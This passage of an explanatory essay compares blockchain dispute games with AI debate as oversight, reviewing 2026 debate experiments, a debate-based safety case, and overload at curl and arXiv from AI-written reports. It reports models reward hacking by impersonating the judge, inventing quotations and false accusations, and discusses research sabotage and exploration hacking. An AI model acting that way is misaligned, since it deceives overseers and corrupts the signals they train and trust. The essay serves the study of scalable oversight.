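The honest side can also disappear because nobody finds checking worthwhile. *One Node, Two Roles* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that Base and Arbitrum let anyone check claims, but checkers earn nothing as long as every claim is correct. A good defense makes attacks rare, which gives checkers even less reason to keep paying for computers.

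One proposed solution is to pay people for proving that they have run the computation. The difficulty is that one operator can run it once and collect payments under many names. Suppose running a computer costs *c* and each additional name costs *d*. If the total reward doesn't fall as more names join, Anchuri and colleagues show that the number of independent operators, each using a single name, can be at most

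1 + 2*d*/*c*.

With the default settings, Arbitrum could support only two such operators. Making each proof cover 16 times as much data raises *d* enough to support 29.

Paying challengers out of a liar's bond may let the liar get the money back. *Hollow Victory* (Lee, 2025) studies an attacker who secretly controls a challenger. If somebody notices the attacker's false claim, the attacker can have the controlled challenger win the dispute first and collect the reward. With a bond of 100 ether, the attacker loses only the fees if challengers receive the whole bond, but at least 99 ether if they receive 1%, as in Arbitrum.

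An attacker who controls no challengers could auction the right to win. Let *D* be the bond, *α* the share that goes to the winner, *n* the number of bidders and *μ* the most by which their valuations of the prize can differ. The attacker's expected loss is

(1 − *α*)*D* + 2*μ*/(*n* + 1).

If the winner gets the full 100 ether, nine challengers bid and their valuations differ by up to 2 ether, the attacker loses only 0.4 ether on average. The winning challenger makes 0.2 ether before expenses and the other eight make nothing, so each challenger can expect only about 0.02 ether before bidding. Few people would check claims for that, and the attacker could cheaply repeat the attack until nobody objected.

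Lee, Nguyen and Lee (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Incentive Design for Challenge-based Blockchain Protocols*, show that honest challengers are hard to protect from losses when only one challenger gets paid. If challengers can buy the right to go first, the honest ones can expect to lose money. If the order is random, the reward has to cover the checking costs of everyone who takes part, because only one of them receives it.

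Sharing the reward among all successful challengers removes the advantage of going first. If fewer than half of them secretly work for the attacker, the attacker loses at least half the bond. But the bond has to grow with the number of challengers. If 100 people each spend 1 ether, the shared reward has to be at least 100 ether.

Arbitrum chose a small reward partly because, according to its FAQ, an attacker can sometimes profit from large rewards by also posting the honest side's bonds. Refunding defenders' costs encourages them to take part without giving an attacker much to recover.

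### Why exact recomputation matters

Each step of a rollup's computation has exactly one correct result, which anyone can find by rerunning the program. An attacker can invent a false history without doing any computation, but the honest side can compare it with the true one and find the first difference. In AI debate, the honest debater can't check an obfuscated argument this way, because they may not know which of its steps are true.

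The fingerprints also depend on there being only one correct history, so honest participants all compute the same fingerprint and can work as a team. But two honest AI debaters might defend the same answer with different sound arguments. The judge couldn't treat these as one claim, and might not be able to tell whether a debater had made a mistake or lost on purpose.

The outcome also depends on the referee. Ethereum can run the last step or check a proof of it, but a human judge sometimes makes mistakes. If a person with a 1% error rate decided each match in Cartesi's 22-round tournament, the correct claim would have about a 20% chance of being eliminated, however much money the honest side had.

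False identities are less of a threat in AI training, because the developer decides who takes part and how many debates to run.

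## Evidence from AI systems, in experiments and in overloaded review

Designers of blockchain dispute systems can calculate what an exhaustion attack would cost, but researchers studying AI debate have to observe what models do. Honest debaters often lost in two experiments from 2026, but mostly in ways that look like persuasion rather than exhaustion. The clearest evidence that AI can create more work than an honest side can handle comes from people who check software and research papers.

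### Debates in front of human and AI judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues tested whether debate helps judges who start with false beliefs. They wrote 100 pairs of statements, each with one true and one false, about technologies that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each defended one statement for three turns of up to 100 words. Both wrote at the same time, so neither had the last word.

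The human judges picked the true statement 41.3% of the time before reading a debate and 57.6% of the time afterwards. Judges who instead questioned a single AI arguing for one of the statements did not improve. The experiment's 507 participants were spread over five versions, so the main result comes from only some of them.

AI judges did worse than this would suggest. Debate raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from 84.9% to 90.4%. But Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to about 79%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing.

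The honest debater therefore failed to convince about 42% of the human judges, but probably not because refuting the other side took too many resources. A false statement about supersonic aircraft takes a few sentences to correct, and the honest debater had 300 words. Carro and colleagues call their task structurally simple because it requires specialist knowledge but not long chains of reasoning. Every debate had the same limits, so the results can't show whether a longer reply would have changed some verdicts.

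Earlier experiments also had mixed results. Carro and colleagues recount that in 2024, debate helped weaker AI judges when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat letting the judge answer alone.

### Training a model through debate

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues used debate to train a model instead of only testing it. RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback) rewards a model according to an AI judge's verdicts. Reward hacking happens when the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

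Researchers at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style math problems, with a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, as the judge. In the ordinary version, the model played Alice, who wrote a solution for the judge to score. In the debate version, the same model also played Bob, who criticized the solution before the judge voted eight times. If six votes went to Alice, she got 0.75 points and Bob got 0.25. The researchers used the answer key only to measure the results.

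Without Bob, Alice soon learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of her solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or a critic. Her accuracy peaked at 72.6% and later declined. With Bob, it peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level. Training directly on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without Bob and training on the answer key.

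Lying was also a poor strategy for Alice. When the researchers told her to give wrong answers, she learned during training to ignore the instruction and ended up about as accurate as usual. Kenton and colleagues suggest that solving the problem was an easier way to win.

Bob was harder to control, because in early trials without a word limit his critiques grew longer until he won almost every debate. The researchers attribute this to the judge's preference for long answers, which makes it persuasion, although it resembles burying an opponent in claims. They restored the balance by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words. The limit also hurts an honest Bob, who may need more than 150 words to explain a subtle mistake.

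This experiment came closest to exhaustion when Alice ran out of turns. The researchers weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its answer to fewer than 50 words. Bob then learned to invent quotations from Alice's solution and to accuse her falsely of misreading the question. These accusations were easy to make, and in the two-turn version Alice had no chance to reply.

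When the researchers gave Alice a rebuttal, the judge's verdicts improved, and her accuracy rose nearly to the level she had reached with the stronger judge. This suggests that some correct solutions had been losing because their defender had run out of turns. But Alice also filled her rebuttals with capital letters and accusations, so some of the improvement may have come from better persuasion.

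### How evenly matched the debaters were

Both experiments used one model for both sides, so neither debater was more capable than the other. The rules were less equal.

| | October 2026 experiment | August 2026 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Turns | Three each | One each, or two for Alice and one for Bob |
| Length | Up to 100 words per turn | No word limit on Alice's solution, 50 to 150 words for critiques and rebuttals |
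| Order | Both write at once | Alice writes first |
| Honest side | The copy defending the true statement | Alice if her answer is right, Bob if it is wrong |

Neither experiment varied the two sides' computation separately, so neither gives a resource ratio for the cost inequality.

The math experiment does suggest one way that debate could create extra work for an honest critic. The judge had to decide only whether Alice's final answer was right, and a solution with a bad step can still end in the right answer. A critic who found the bad step might therefore have to solve the whole problem to show that the answer was wrong. In theory, a critic in a debate needs to find only one local mistake, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their setup removes some of this advantage.

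This cost was bearable because the problems were short. Neither experiment used obfuscated arguments like those from OpenAI's debates in 2019 and 2020.

### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe for a particular use. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The agent works in a datacenter with no outside connection, on tasks that would take a person 5 to 15 days. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The company trains the agent through prover-estimator debate, with Alice as the prover and Bob as the estimator.

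The sketch makes several demanding assumptions about what the debaters can do:

- Bob needs at most a polynomial factor more computation than Alice.
- Training can find this Bob in a realistic amount of time.
- Neither debater deliberately avoids good moves during training, a problem called exploration hacking.
- Alice can support most true answers with stable arguments.

The first assumption rules out the worst forms of exhaustion, but a polynomial factor can still be far too large to be practical, as the earlier calculation for prover-estimator debate showed.

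The evidence for the second assumption is weak, as the sketch acknowledges. The evidence is that computers can efficiently solve some much simpler games in which one player commits to a strategy first. The sketch also raises Barnes's worry that a model may need an enormous argument to justify something it learned from experience.

If Alice's argument is unstable, the protocol returns no answer. The sketch treats this as safe, since no answer is better than a false one, but it makes the system less useful.

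The final research report faces a stricter test, because the company uses it only if it passes every one of several debates. If an honest report passes each debate 95% of the time, and the debates are independent, it will pass ten in a row about 60% of the time. Extra debates make it harder for a false report to pass, but they also give a dishonest critic more chances to block a true one.

### Testing whether the honest side has enough computation

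Two of the several methods the sketch suggests for detecting exploration hacking could also help detect exhaustion. One is best-of-*n* sampling, which lets a model make *n* attempts and keeps the best. The other is to keep training Bob while Alice stays the same. If Alice's score then falls sharply, Bob had been missing good replies.

To test for exhaustion, researchers could give Bob false arguments with known flaws and measure how his chance of finding the flaw changes with the number of attempts. Suppose each independent attempt has a 10% chance of finding the flaw, and Bob recognizes the flaw when he finds it. He needs 22 attempts for a 90% chance of success. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance, he needs about 2,300. If his chance of success hardly improves even after thousands of attempts, the argument is effectively obfuscated for a model of his ability.

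The researchers should also vary the dishonest side's computation, to see whether Bob's burden grows with Alice's budget or depends only on the task.

Kenton and colleagues ran an experiment close to the second test. They kept Alice's solutions fixed and used the answer key to train Bob in two ways. He learned to judge the solutions accurately when they rewarded him for judging them himself, but improved only slowly when they rewarded him for convincing the judge of the right verdict. The main obstacle on these problems was therefore probably a stubborn or inconsistent judge, and more computation for Bob wouldn't necessarily have helped.

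### Security reports at curl

Curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, with perhaps 30 billion installations. In 2019 the project began paying people who found security flaws in the program. By mid-2025 it had paid more than $90,000 for 81 genuine flaws, or about $1,100 each.

AI then made it easy to write a convincing-looking report. In *Death by a thousand slops* (2025), curl's founder, Daniel Stenberg, wrote that only about 5% of that year's reports had described real vulnerabilities. About 20% were obviously careless AI output, and he suspected AI in many of the other bad ones.

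Three or four members of the seven-person security team spent 30 minutes to three hours each on every report, or 1.5 to 12 hours of work in total. One report in 20 identified a genuine flaw, so the team spent roughly 30 to 240 hours for each flaw it found. Some members had only about three hours a week for curl.

If someone can produce a report with AI in ten minutes, the team spends between 9 and 72 minutes for every minute that person spends. The resource ratio is then between 0.014 and 0.11, low enough for a few careless people to overwhelm a small team.

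Stenberg thought many of these people sincerely believed they were helping, because AI marketing had misled them, while others hoped for a reward. The case is good evidence of how unevenly the effort can fall on the two sides, but it doesn't show anyone using exhaustion as a strategy.

Banning people did little because they could open new accounts, just as one attacker can use many identities on a blockchain. Others suggested charging a fee, refunded for a proper report, which would work like a bond in a blockchain dispute. Stenberg thought a fee would be too hostile for a project that wants to be open to everyone, and hard to administer.

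Curl instead ended the payments on February 1, 2026. Honest researchers lost their reward too, and Stenberg had expected this to put off some of the most skilled ones.

The reports soon improved greatly, but their number did not fall. In *High-Quality Chaos* (April 2026), Stenberg reported that careless AI reports were no longer a problem and that 15% to 16% of reports described real vulnerabilities. Reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. Ending the payments may have discouraged careless reporters, but the AI tools were also improving, so it isn't clear which mattered more.

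### Overload from accurate reports

By May the team was receiving more than one report a day, according to *The pressure* (2026). Stenberg spent almost all his working time on them, and his wife had begun to worry about his hours. In his email newsletter, *Daniel's week* (2026), he wrote that he got 18 reports within 24 hours. Two years earlier, the project had received that many in two months.

An accurate report can take more work than a false one. The team has to confirm the flaw, fix it, find out when it first appeared and write a public warning. Even reports that don't describe a vulnerability may describe something worth fixing. *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026) gives the team's verdicts on 45 findings from one AI tool. Five were vulnerabilities, 36 were ordinary bugs, three weren't bugs at all, and one was completely wrong and gave advice that would have created the flaw it described.

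The curl project later went further and refused security reports throughout July 2026, except from customers with paid support. An honest researcher who found a flaw that month had to wait until August to report it, and users remained exposed in the meantime. Since October 26 the project has asked people to report less serious flaws in public, so that more volunteers can help. This also gives attackers more time to use a flaw before curl releases the fix.

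When the curl team runs out of time, curl's users lose, but nobody wins a verdict as a litigant does when the other side gives up. Someone who wanted a particular flaw to stay unfixed could exploit this by flooding the team with plausible reports, but Stenberg attributes the actual flood to rewards and better tools, not to sabotage.

### The limit on papers at arXiv

ArXiv is a free online archive where researchers post papers before peer review. Volunteer moderators screen the submissions. Until recently, the time it takes to write a paper limited how many the moderators had to read.

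The September figures come from Boboris's *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), which announced a new limit on submissions. The October figure comes from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

| Month | Submissions | Average per day |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | 329 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | 686 |
| September 2026, before the limit | 40,363 | 1,345 |
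| October 2026, after the limit | about 42,000 | about 1,355 |

The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, about 22 per 100 papers. 闻乐 (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet QbitAI that submissions in arXiv's main AI category had grown more than sixfold in two years, while those in other categories had roughly doubled.

Since October 1, arXiv has limited each person to two submissions a month. Boboris calls this a stopgap while arXiv improves its tools and works out what to expect from researchers who use AI. Total submissions still rose by about 4% in October, mostly because the month had an extra day. The daily average rose by less than 1%, compared with growth of about 3% a month over the previous two years. The limit may have slowed the growth, but one month is too little to tell.

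A limit per person doesn't cap the total number of submissions, since any number of people can submit. It also applies only to the person who submits the paper, so the blogger telescoper (2026) expects large teams to get around it by taking turns submitting.

A researcher who works alone and finishes three sound papers in a month has to wait to submit the third. Rejected papers also count towards the limit of two, so two rejections block a researcher until the next month. This gives people a reason to check their work before submitting it, but it also makes a moderator's mistake more harmful to an honest author.

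Most of the extra work at arXiv, as at curl, doesn't seem to come from people trying to deceive anyone. ArXiv's complaints include papers with very little content and single studies split into several papers. Such papers may be entirely true, but moderators still have to read them.

Another arXiv rule makes some careless papers much easier to reject. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors risk a one-year suspension if a paper contains clear evidence of unchecked AI output, such as references to papers that don't exist or a leftover instruction to fill in the real numbers. A moderator can confirm a fake reference in minutes without judging the science, but a deliberate liar would remove such traces before submitting.
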